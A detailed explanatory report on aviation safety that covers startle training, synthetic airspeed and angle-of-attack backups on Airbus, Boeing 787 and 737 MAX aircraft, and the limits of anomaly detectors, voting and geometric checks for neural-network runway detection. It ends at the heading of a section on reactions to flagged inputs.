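Training can improve a pilot's response to the unexpected. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes a technique for recovering from startle. Researchers tried it on 40 volunteer pilots from KLM, who gathered information and assessed the situation better after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone. The sessions fitted into the time airlines already set aside for recurrent training.

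Varying the practice also seems to help. In another Dutch experiment, ten airline pilots rehearsed engine and rudder failures in a mixed order with little warning, while ten others rehearsed them in a predictable order. Both groups then unexpectedly faced the two failures together on a flight. Nine pilots from the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two from the predictable group. This is a large effect for half an hour of practice, but the test came soon afterwards.

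It is less clear how long such gains last. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Gillen, who studied startle training, called for research over longer intervals. *Recovery from startle and surprise* also notes that researchers had used only simulators to test methods pilots can use to calm themselves.

Simulator training can also mislead pilots. Airbus' *The Adverse Effects of Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios* warns about instructors who block two pitot probes at once. The system then rejects the correct speed because the two false ones agree, and the simulator stays in normal law. The trainee therefore never feels the change in roll control that troubled the pilot of Air France 447.

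Redesign can remove the pilots' deadline, as the new MCAS does when a single angle-of-attack reading is false. The evidence for this comes from engineering analysis and test flights of particular failures, so it does not depend on how a surprised pilot behaves. A more modest redesign tells pilots what the fault is. The results of Zheng and colleagues fit this idea, since airline pilots matched test pilots when a warning identified the problem. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated message for cases like Air France 447, and the NTSB asked for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts occur at once.

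Design changes bring new risks. The algorithm that pitched Qantas 72 down was written to fix a weakness that a test flight had exposed in the previous one. Designers also cannot foresee every failure, so crews will still have to deal with some that no message describes.

Even so, the case for redesign is stronger than the case for training when the crew has only seconds to respond. In the stall experiment, pilots who had just practised the recovery still got its most important step wrong more often than not when the stall surprised them. No airline can keep its crews that recently practised for an event most of them will never face. The case for training is stronger for failures that leave a few minutes to think, provided the aircraft stays under control in the meantime.

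## Could the automation keep flying instead of disconnecting?

When ice blocks all three of an A330's pitot probes, the angle-of-attack vanes and accelerometers usually keep working, and the computers still have a good estimate of the aircraft's weight. These data are enough to calculate an airspeed without the probes. Engineers call such calculated values synthetic air data. A synthetic airspeed can reveal a faulty probe, give the pilots a number to fly by, or let the autopilot stay engaged.

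### An airspeed from weight and angle of attack

The wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight W multiplied by the load factor n, which is 1 in steady level flight. Lift also equals the pressure of the oncoming air multiplied by the wing area S and a lift coefficient. Below the stall, the coefficient rises almost in a straight line with the angle of attack α, so it is roughly k(α − α₀), where α₀ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift. Setting the two expressions for lift equal and solving for speed gives

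V = √( 2nW / (ρ₀ S k (α − α₀)) )

where ρ₀ is the density of air at sea level, 1.225 kg/m³. V is then the equivalent airspeed, which is close to calibrated airspeed at low altitude and somewhat below it in cruise.

For example, an A330-200 with a mass of 205 tonnes and a wing area of 361.6 square metres might cruise at 35,000 feet with an angle of attack of 2.5 degrees. If α₀ is −3 degrees and k is 0.0947 per degree, the lift coefficient is 0.521 and V is 132 metres per second, or 257 knots. This value of k was chosen so that correct inputs give the correct speed. The computer can convert V to a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots using static pressure, which iced pitot probes do not affect.

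| Error in the inputs | Calculated speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 knots | |
| Weight 5% too high | 263 knots | +6 |
| Angle of attack 1 degree too high | 236 knots | −21 |
| Angle of attack 1 degree too low | 284 knots | +27 |
| Load factor of 1.1 ignored | 245 knots | −12 |

Weight errors have little effect because the estimated speed varies with the square root of weight, so 5% too much weight adds only 2.5% to the speed. Errors in the angle-of-attack vane matter far more, since one degree is a large part of the 5.5 degrees between the wing's angle in cruise and its zero-lift angle. The average effect is 24 knots per degree, close to the BEA's figure for cruise. A degree matters far less on approach, so the estimate is least accurate in cruise, the phase in which ice crystal blockages of the probes usually occur.

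The last row of the table shows why the computer needs accelerometers. A level turn at 25 degrees of bank takes a load factor of 1.1, and a formula that ignored this would treat the extra angle of attack as a loss of speed.

A real system also needs a different value of k for each flap setting and Mach number. Beyond the stall, the straight line no longer holds, so the formula gives a wrong speed even with accurate inputs.

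The same equation can check the vanes. If two of them stuck at 4.5 degrees in this example, the equation would give a speed of 220 knots. Working pitot probes would differ from that by 37 knots, which could reveal the fault even if the two stuck vanes outvoted the healthy one.

### Airbus: from coloured bands to an autopilot that stays on

Airbus' first version was the Back-Up Speed Scale. Barthe (2007), in the company's safety magazine, presented it as a replacement for the pitch and thrust tables that crews otherwise had to look up. It was standard on the A380 and optional on the A320, A330 and A340. The scale showed coloured bands based on angle of attack instead of a speed in knots. FlightGlobal reported that altitude came from GPS, supplemented by the radio altimeter near the ground.

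Crews could use the scale only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped Air France 447 at 35,000 feet. The scale also did not keep the autopilot engaged.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes the successor, the Digital Back-Up Speed. The aircraft calculates it from angle of attack, weight and load factor, like the estimate above, and shows it as a number on the normal speed scale. Airbus puts its accuracy at ±15 knots and draws a line through the last digit as a reminder of this. In the cruise example, a vane error of 0.6 to 0.7 degrees or a weight error of 12% would cause a 15-knot error.

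Pilots turn the backup speed on and off with a button. Airbus made the switch reversible because most pitot icing is temporary. The A330's change of control law, by contrast, usually lasts until landing.

The autopilot can also compare the last working ADR with the estimate. Because the estimate has an error of 15 knots, this comparison would miss small faults, but it would easily reveal an iced probe that reads 95 knots too low.

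| Air data still available | Autopilot before the upgrade | Autopilot after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Two ADRs that agree | Available | Available |
| One ADR | Lost | Available, but no automatic landing |
| Digital backup speed only | Lost | Follows targets the crew select, no automatic landing |
| None | Lost | Holds level flight and heading only, with flaps and slats retracted |

The autothrust and flight directors stay on in the same cases. In the last row, the autothrust tries to keep the aircraft near the middle of its safe speed range without any measured or synthetic airspeed.

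According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), the autopilot upgrades have cut autopilot losses after system failures by 70%. This figure also covers flight management and landing gear faults. Flight management faults caused most of the reported losses, so the improvement for air data faults alone could be much larger or smaller. The backup speed activates more than once a day across the fleet.

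Most older aircraft still lack digital backup speed. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) describes it as available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021, but by the 2026 edition only 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s had it. The autopilot upgrades had reached 52% and 25%, respectively. Airbus provides the software free to operators of eligible aircraft, and the work usually takes less than five hours.

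Two changes address problems from Air France 447. A red "STALL" message now accompanies the audible stall warning, and a new function limits pitch in alternate law. With the flaps retracted, the computers limit the pitch a pilot can reach by holding the stick back, and they apply a second limit when the stick is released. The function works without any air data because pitch comes from the inertial references. It only delays a stall, because an aircraft with too little thrust can stall at a modest pitch. Airbus had installed the function on 20% of the A320 family and on no A330s.

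On the A350, the computers monitor the ADRs and switch the displayed airspeed automatically, so the pilots do not have to choose a source. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes such a function, which removes a faulty sensor's readings and calculates a backup speed if all the pitot readings are wrong. It can also derive airspeed from the engines, which Airbus considers less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. Airbus designed the upgrades for older types to bring them close to the A350's standard, so the A350's autopilot presumably stays on in at least the situations where the upgraded aircraft's does.

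### The 787: a second speed, but still a handover

Boeing's 787 also calculates an airspeed from angle of attack and inertial data. *Synthetic air data system*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the calculation uses the aircraft's mass, which the system checks after take-off. That check should at least catch a badly wrong mass entered before departure. The article gives no accuracy for the calculated airspeed.

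ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes how a 787 used this speed in December 2015, on a Jetstar flight from Melbourne to Singapore. At 40,000 feet the aircraft flew into ice crystals, which affected all three pitot systems, and the voted airspeed fell far below the synthetic one. The large difference triggered an AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE message and disconnected the autopilot. Twice, the voted speed also dropped so low that the system treated it as missing for more than a tenth of a second, which put the flight controls into secondary mode.

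The airspeeds returned to normal after about 17 seconds, but the aircraft stayed in secondary mode, which has no autopilot, for the rest of the flight. Unlike the thirteen crews the BEA studied, this crew followed the procedure. They used the published table to set pitch and thrust and to identify the most accurate speed, then flew by hand to Darwin, dumped fuel and landed.

In March 2014, the voted speed on another 787 fell below 30 knots for only a quarter of a second, and the flight controls changed mode. That crew restored normal mode four minutes later by switching the primary flight computers off and on, as their procedures allowed.

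After the Jetstar incident, Boeing increased how long the airspeed must be missing before the mode changes. It also reduced how quickly the 787's control column can become lighter. The column lightens as the airspeed falls because the elevators have less effect at low speed. If the measured speed falls while the real speed is high, a pilot can pull on the lighter column hard enough to overstress the aircraft.

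An airliner cruising at 40,000 feet cannot be flying at 30 knots, so there was good reason to prefer the synthetic speed. Boeing used it to detect the fault but did not let the autopilot fly on it, possibly because the safe speed range is narrow at that height and an approximate speed is risky to follow. Even so, the disconnection left the crew to fly by hand with the same uncertainty about their speed.

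### Enhanced angle of attack on the 737 MAX

As redesigned in 2020, MCAS shuts down when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, but it cannot identify the faulty one. Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system, which US law calls a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", is meant to do that. In *737 MAX* (2021), a forum discussion, one pilot wrote that Boeing had undertaken to add a third source of angle of attack, which was widely believed to be synthetic, or calculated.

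The system that Boeing describes is different. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), five software monitors compare each vane's behaviour with what the aircraft is doing. Boeing gives three examples:

- As the nose lifts at take-off, a working vane swings briefly to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has built up speed, the vane should settle near zero.
- If a bird hits the vane, the reading can jump very high while the heater stops drawing current.

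If a vane fails one of these checks, the software either blocks its data or replaces the angle with a default value. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" and the side of the faulty vane. Boeing's account mentions no third angle that the computers continuously calculate and compare with the vanes, so the default value is only a limited substitute. It is probably good enough for correcting airspeed and altitude, since even the large error on Lion Air 610 changed those readings only slightly soon after take-off, but it could not warn of a real stall.

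Checking each vane against its expected behaviour doesn't require a majority vote, so it suits an aircraft with only two vanes. The faulty vane on Lion Air 610 would probably have failed the second check, because it read far too high throughout the flight. If a bird did hit the vane on Ethiopian 302, the third check would have applied.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is useful evidence about known kinds of failure, but a vane that froze at a believable angle may never have been recorded as a failure. It is unclear whether any of the three published checks would catch a vane that freezes in cruise, or how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

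If a false reading still triggers the stick shaker, the pilots can pull a new switch to silence it. Canada's regulator required the switch because the noise and vibration made it harder to keep flying safely. The switch could also silence a genuine warning. That risk seems acceptable if a message has already identified a faulty vane, but is greater if the crew has to decide that the warning is false. Crews can fail to act on a genuine warning, as the pilots of Air France 447 did when a correct stall warning sounded for 54 seconds.

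### The retrofit deadlines

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the two retrofit deadlines that Congress tied to the approval of the largest MAX, the 737-10. One year after that approval, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the enhanced system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing has to pay for the retrofit, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

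The FAA (2026) certified the smallest model, the 737-7, first. It did so on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes that included updates to the flight control software and crew alerts. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) lists the enhanced system as standard on both the 737-7 and the 737-10.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, which puts the deadlines in October 2027 and October 2029. Boeing had 1,555 orders for the model and expected to begin deliveries within months (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first. In early December, Canada's regulator expected to approve the model within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

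Until the retrofit is complete, most MAX crews will fly with the 2020 software, so a single false angle-of-attack reading can still start the stick shaker.

### Estimating the airflow from motion

The lift formula needs a vane to measure the angle of attack, but some newer methods estimate that angle without one by combining a pitot tube with inertial sensors. Tchonkeu, Berkane and Hamel (2026) designed such an estimator for small fixed-wing drones and tested it on recorded data from real flights (*Pitot-Aided Attitude and Air Velocity Estimation with Almost Global Asymptotic Stability Guarantees*).

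Their estimator continuously estimates the forward, sideways and vertical components of the drone's velocity through the air. It uses gyroscope and accelerometer readings to predict how these components change. A pitot tube measures only the forward component, and the estimator uses the difference between the measurement and the prediction to correct all three. It then calculates the angle of attack from the ratio of vertical to total air velocity.

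A single pitot tube measures only forward airspeed, so it can correct the sideways and vertical estimates only if the drone manoeuvres. When the drone turns or pitches, an error in either estimate shows up in the forward direction. Tchonkeu and colleagues prove that the errors shrink towards zero if the drone pitches and turns enough. Turning alone is enough if the estimator can assume that the drone is not slipping sideways.

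Airliners spend hours flying straight, which is the hardest case for this method. The proof also assumes that the wind changes slowly. At a true airspeed of 461 knots, a sudden 12-knot updraught that the estimator had not yet taken into account could produce an error of 1.5 degrees, which is the whole margin between cruise and the stall warning. Because the method needs a working pitot tube, it might help with frozen vanes, as on Lufthansa 1829, but not when every probe has iced up.

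A neural network could replace the equations. An engineer would train it on recorded flights to predict airspeed or angle of attack from the remaining sensors, without measuring the wing's lift coefficient at every Mach number and flap setting. Its average error on ordinary flights would be a poor guide to its safety, because the estimate matters most in severe icing or close to a stall, and airline recordings contain few examples of either. To test it fairly, the engineer would have to keep whole flights with such events out of the training data and report the largest errors as well as the average.

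### Air Algérie 5017: the autopilot that stayed on

Keeping the automation engaged can also be deadly. On 24 July 2014, an MD-83 flown for Air Algérie by the Spanish airline Swiftair crashed in Mali, killing all 116 people on board. In September 2026, the Paris Criminal Court found Swiftair guilty of corporate manslaughter (ch-aviation, *French court finds Swiftair guilty of corporate manslaughter*).

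The MD-83's autothrottle controlled thrust using the engine pressure ratio, the pressure at the back of the engine divided by the pressure at its inlet. Investigators concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the inlet sensors on both engines, and that the crew had probably not turned on the system that heats them. A falsely low inlet reading makes the ratio too high, which overstates the thrust. The autothrottle therefore held the engines below the power needed for level flight.

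The autopilot kept the aircraft at 31,000 feet by gradually raising the nose. The speed fell from about 290 to 200 knots in under six minutes. By the lift formula, maintaining the same lift at the lower speed requires the wing's angle above zero lift to increase by a factor of (290/200)², or about 2.1. The aircraft stalled with the autopilot still engaged.

The false data concerned thrust, so a synthetic airspeed would have agreed with the real one and would not have exposed the fault. The clearest sign of trouble was that the aircraft kept losing speed in level flight at what looked like normal cruise power. The autopilot's steady correction hid this from anyone not watching the speed, as Bainbridge had warned good automation could.

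The accident also weakens Airbus' case for using engine sensors as a dependable source of airspeed. The sensors may cope well with insects or dust, but ice crystals can block them, possibly in the same cloud that blocks the pitot probes.

### When is substitution safer than a handover?

The case for substitution is strongest for brief pitot icing in steady cruise. On Air France 447, an autopilot that only held the wings level and the altitude constant through the minute of false readings would probably have been enough, provided the thrust was about right. The angle-of-attack vanes were still working, so the computers could have calculated a backup speed to check that the thrust was right.

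The error in the backup speed has to be small compared with the safety margin. In the A330 example, the stall warning's margin of 1.5 degrees equals a slowdown of about 30 knots. A 15-knot error would use up half of that, leaving enough for level flight but not much for a climb or a steep turn. Close to the ground, the pilots need a more precise speed and have less time to correct a mistake, so Airbus is right to give up automatic landing when the aircraft relies on the backup speed.

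Substitution is much riskier if the same cause can affect both the failed sensors and their replacement. For example, an aircraft with iced probes and frozen vanes could calculate a believable but false speed. Airbus' last resort, which holds altitude without any air data, avoids that problem but closely resembles what happened on Air Algérie 5017. If the thrust were too low, the autopilot would raise the nose to hold altitude, as it did on that flight. It would need a limit based on something it can still measure, such as pitch, and would have to descend or alert the crew well before reaching that limit.

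Even then, an early alert is better than an immediate disconnection. Pilots who learn that the autopilot is flying on a backup speed can find the procedure and compare the instruments while the aircraft stays level. If they have to take over, they will have had time to prepare, unlike the crew of Air France 447.

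## Can voting and anomaly detection protect a learned component?

Voting, tolerances and confirmation times work on air data because engineers know what a vane measures and roughly how it fails. They know much less about a neural network. Researchers at Stanford and at the avionics maker Thales have both tested ways of catching a network's mistakes while it runs. Both used the task of finding the runway in a camera image so that a computer can work out the aircraft's position during an approach.

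### What engineers lose with a neural network

An A321 has three vanes that measure the same angle, but two networks given the same image depend on a single measurement, so fog that hides the runway affects both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers have no straightforward alternative to a network for complex vision tasks, so there is no simpler calculation to compare it with either.

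Engineers can list the ways a vane fails, even if the list is incomplete. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers cannot do this for a network. Aviation safety cases rest on engineers specifying and understanding every step of a component, whereas a network learns its behaviour from data. Good results on test images do not show whether the network has learned the shape of a runway or relies on something that merely accompanies runways in the training images.

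There is also no obvious tolerance to set for a learned component. Boeing could base its 5.5-degree limit on sensor accuracy and airflow, but no law of physics determines how dark an image can get before the network's answer becomes unreliable. Small errors also matter, because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

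### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Dario and colleagues built a simple one. They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values of each property, for example the outermost 1%. The detector flags a new image if any of the four properties is outside its limits. If the limits for each property exclude 1% of ordinary images, the detector will flag up to 4% of them.

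Other detectors look inside the network, which turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. A detector can store the features of training images and score a new image by its average squared distance from the nearest k of them:

score = (1/k) × Σ ‖z − zᵢ‖²

Here z is the new image's features and the zᵢ are the stored neighbours. A still simpler method rejects answers when the network's own confidence is too low.

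An engineer can set an anomaly detector's false alarm rate on familiar images by choosing a threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. This doesn't show how many bad inputs the detector will catch. Measuring that would take a representative sample of the situations nobody thought to include in training.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A vane frozen at 4.2 degrees gives an ordinary but false reading, while a network may correctly handle an unusual input, such as a runway under a strangely coloured sky. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors measure the network's uncertainty or the distance between features instead of unfamiliarity. A network can be uncertain about a familiar scene because the scene is ambiguous, and an unfamiliar scene can produce familiar features. They found that larger models and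 more data did not remove this mismatch.

Dario and colleagues trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, all of different runways. The detector made a mistake on 20% of the test images, by a fairly strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. They then used three monitors to choose which images to reject. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach path the system was designed for, the second was the four-property detector, and the third compared the network's features with those from its correct answers. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

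| Monitor | Images rejected | Network wrong on the rejected images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Internal features | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 24% | 48% |

Rejecting 41% of the images caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41%. The image-property detector was hardly better than chance. Errors occurred on 21% of the images it flagged as unusual, against 20% of all images. Only the monitor of internal features did much better than random selection, and it still missed four out of five errors.

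Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Their other conclusion, that the monitors complement each other, is less well supported. It relies on the monitors' gains nearly adding up, but random rejections would nearly add up too.

They also degraded the test images to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. Under strong noise the image-property detector caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. In medium fog it rejected 79% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Under a medium frosted blur the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the detector caught only 16% of those errors, perhaps because such a blur changes the four properties very little. The monitor of internal features did no better on the blur. Noise also corrupts the features it depends on, and under the strongest noise it caught just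 6% of the errors.

The Stanford monitor has a much better headline result, an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad input a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues broke down the network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns and trained the monitor to detect from 34 of them whether the network had found enough of the runway. But the test used an artificial dataset and, as the frosted blur showed, a monitor can do well on one kind of degradation and badly on another.

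### How many false alarms per hour?

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate per frame would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

The usual remedy is a confirmation time, such as reacting only after ten flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of ten false alarms in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, and a confirmed false alarm would happen about once in 10¹⁵ hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever triggered the first alarm is probably still there a thirtieth of a second later. In the next table, false alarms still average 1% of frames, and only the chance that a false alarm continues changes.

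| Chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame | Confirmed false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | about one in 10¹⁵ hours |
| 50% | about 1 an hour |
| 90% | about 42 an hour |

In the last row, false alarms come in runs that average ten frames. There are 108 runs an hour, and 39% of them last long enough to be confirmed. The confirmation time still removes 96% of the alarms, but the calculation that assumed independence was wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

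Waiting for ten frames takes a third of a second, in which an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers 24 metres. Any fault shorter than that gets through, as the spikes on Qantas 72 got past a one-second limit. The rule also delays the detection of real faults if the detector misses a frame, because each miss restarts the count. If misses are independent, a detector that flags 90% of bad frames takes 0.6 seconds on average to flag ten in a row, and one that flags only half of them takes 68 seconds.

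A less brittle rule adds up evidence over time instead of restarting after every miss. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies this idea to software that follows an object through a video, with a statistical limit on false alerts. Detection could be slower for slow-moving objects, because the tracking got worse only gradually. A slowly drifting vane poses the same difficulty.

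How much confirmation helps in practice seems to depend on what causes the false alarms. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that false fire alarms fell from 52% to 4%, and attributes most of the drop to requiring a detection to persist over several frames. Mistakes that flicker on and off are the easiest to remove this way.

Missed objects in driving data are harder to detect. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that finds road users with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A frame counted as a failure if the network missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car, and 918 of the 6,019 test frames were failures. The monitor, itself a small neural network, checked the first network's internal features for signs of a miss.

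| Share of failures the monitor has to catch | Good frames it flags by mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would catch about 872 failures and raise nearly 3,900 false alarms. Using four successive frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate only from 82% to 76%. The monitor learned how to combine the four frames rather than using a simple count, but the small gain suggests that consecutive frames contained little new information. This monitor could reach a 1% false alarm rate only by missing most failures.

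The lidar network's own confidence was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because a crowded scene gives the network more objects to miss and more chances to detect one with high confidence. When the network misses a pedestrian, it produces no low-confidence detection to reject. Standard tests can hide this problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the usual benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects because it scores whether a method spots wrong detections, which leaves out objects the network never detected.

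### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If a detector can't reliably recognise a wrong answer, an engineer could run several networks and take a vote. Software engineers tried this long before neural networks were common. In "N-version programming", separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program variant for the A310's slats and flaps. The system disconnected if the two outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time.

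Advocates of N-version programming assumed that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

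Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected under the formula Knight and Leveson used for independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so the cause was that some parts of the problem were harder, not that the students had the same teacher.

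The experiment covered one short program, and Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can show that programs fail independently when failure rates must be as low as aviation demands.

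Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs. They got 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages, and found 429 joint failures where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

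Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for three programs voting. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio can outvote it. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of its programs were wrong on each.

### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

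Those were ordinary programs, even if an AI had written them. Trained networks often learn from the same data, which gives them an extra reason to fail together.

The largest body of evidence concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for anyone designing a vote, who would naturally choose the most accurate models.

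*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that some wrong options attract almost every model, so raw agreement overstates how alike two particular models are. That is a fair objection to using these figures to compare models, but voting still fails when the models choose the same wrong answer, whether because they share a flaw or because the question is misleading. Confidence may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a very small sample, that models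 from different companies were often confident about the wrong answers they shared.

Vision networks are closer to the landing problem. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined up to five detectors in a driving simulator. Networks with different designs corrected more of each other's errors than networks with similar designs, which tended to miss the same things. A majority vote of four designs scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, slightly above the best single network at 0.588. Adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the vote's score to 0.559. When they gave one network the views from five cameras, the vote became less accurate with each added camera, partly because the outer cameras had a poorer view of the scene.

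Different kinds of sensor ought to do better than different networks sharing a camera. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same real scenes and recorded which networks found each of 187,544 objects. The fourth column gives the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both networks would miss an object if they failed independently.

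| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The miss rates are high because the count includes small and partly hidden objects. Distance is one reason for the shared misses, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors, but within every distance band both networks still missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. The relative excess is largest within 10 metres, where shared misses were nearly twice as common as expected.

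Even so, the second sensor is valuable. Lidar found 22% of all objects when the camera did not, and the camera found 9% when lidar did not. Requiring the sensors to agree loses these extra detections, while accepting a detection from either sensor keeps them but also lets in both sensors' false detections. The second sensor's benefit also disappears if a fault affects the data before the system combines them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives frozen frames and delays as examples. Physically different sensors can also share a weakness in their software. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar can both fail to separate a stationary object from its background.

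### Checking the network against the runway

A runway has a known size, shape and position, and this gives the landing system something to check the network against that doesn't come from training data. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that aircraft use to detect faulty satellite signals:

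1. The network marks the runway's four corners in the image and gives an uncertainty for each.
2. The computer finds the aircraft position and attitude from which the real runway would best match those corners.
3. It calculates where the real corners would appear from there and compares them with the network's corners.
4. If the mismatch is larger than the uncertainties can explain, it rejects the answer.

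Four corners give eight pixel coordinates. Position and attitude take up six, leaving two for the check. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the network's uncertainty estimates are correct, the total squared mismatch, measured in units of those uncertainties, exceeds a threshold τ by chance with probability e^(−τ/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives a 1% false alarm rate per image, and 23 gives one in 100,000. The engineer can calculate these rates without collecting examples of bad images, but they depend on the uncertainty estimates, which may be wrong on unfamiliar images. Even then, if the network misplaces one corner and gives it a low uncertainty, the resulting shape will often match no possible view of the runway.

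The check cannot detect errors that look exactly like a movement of the aircraft, as *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the network shifts all four corners as though the aircraft were further to the right, the computer finds a position further to the right with zero mismatch. With four corners, six of the eight independent ways to be wrong are undetectable for this reason. More reference points would leave more coordinates to spare, but one network marks them all and could shift them together.

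Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculate a "protection level", a limit on how wrong the estimated position could be after the check has passed. The system counts as available only while this limit is smaller than the largest error the landing can tolerate. An unrestricted fault could move the estimate by any amount, so to get a finite limit they have to assume which faults can occur and how often. Those assumptions require the list of failure modes that is missing for a learned component.

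Other instruments can cover some of the blind spot because errors in the image do not affect them. A radio altimeter measures height directly. Inertial sensors help establish how far the aircraft could have moved between frames. At 140 knots it moves about 2.4 metres, so a sudden 50-metre jump in its estimated position must be an error, even if the image looks normal. These checks suit a runway because its position is charted, but they help much less with a pedestrian, whose size and position are not known in advance.

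## What should a learned system do once an input has been flagged?

Anomaly detectors for neural networks raise many false alarms and miss many errors. A learned system will therefore often react to flags on good inputs, so its reaction has to be safe whether the flag is right or wrong. Aircraft designers have used six basic reactions, and an accident, an incident or a redesign has tested each one.

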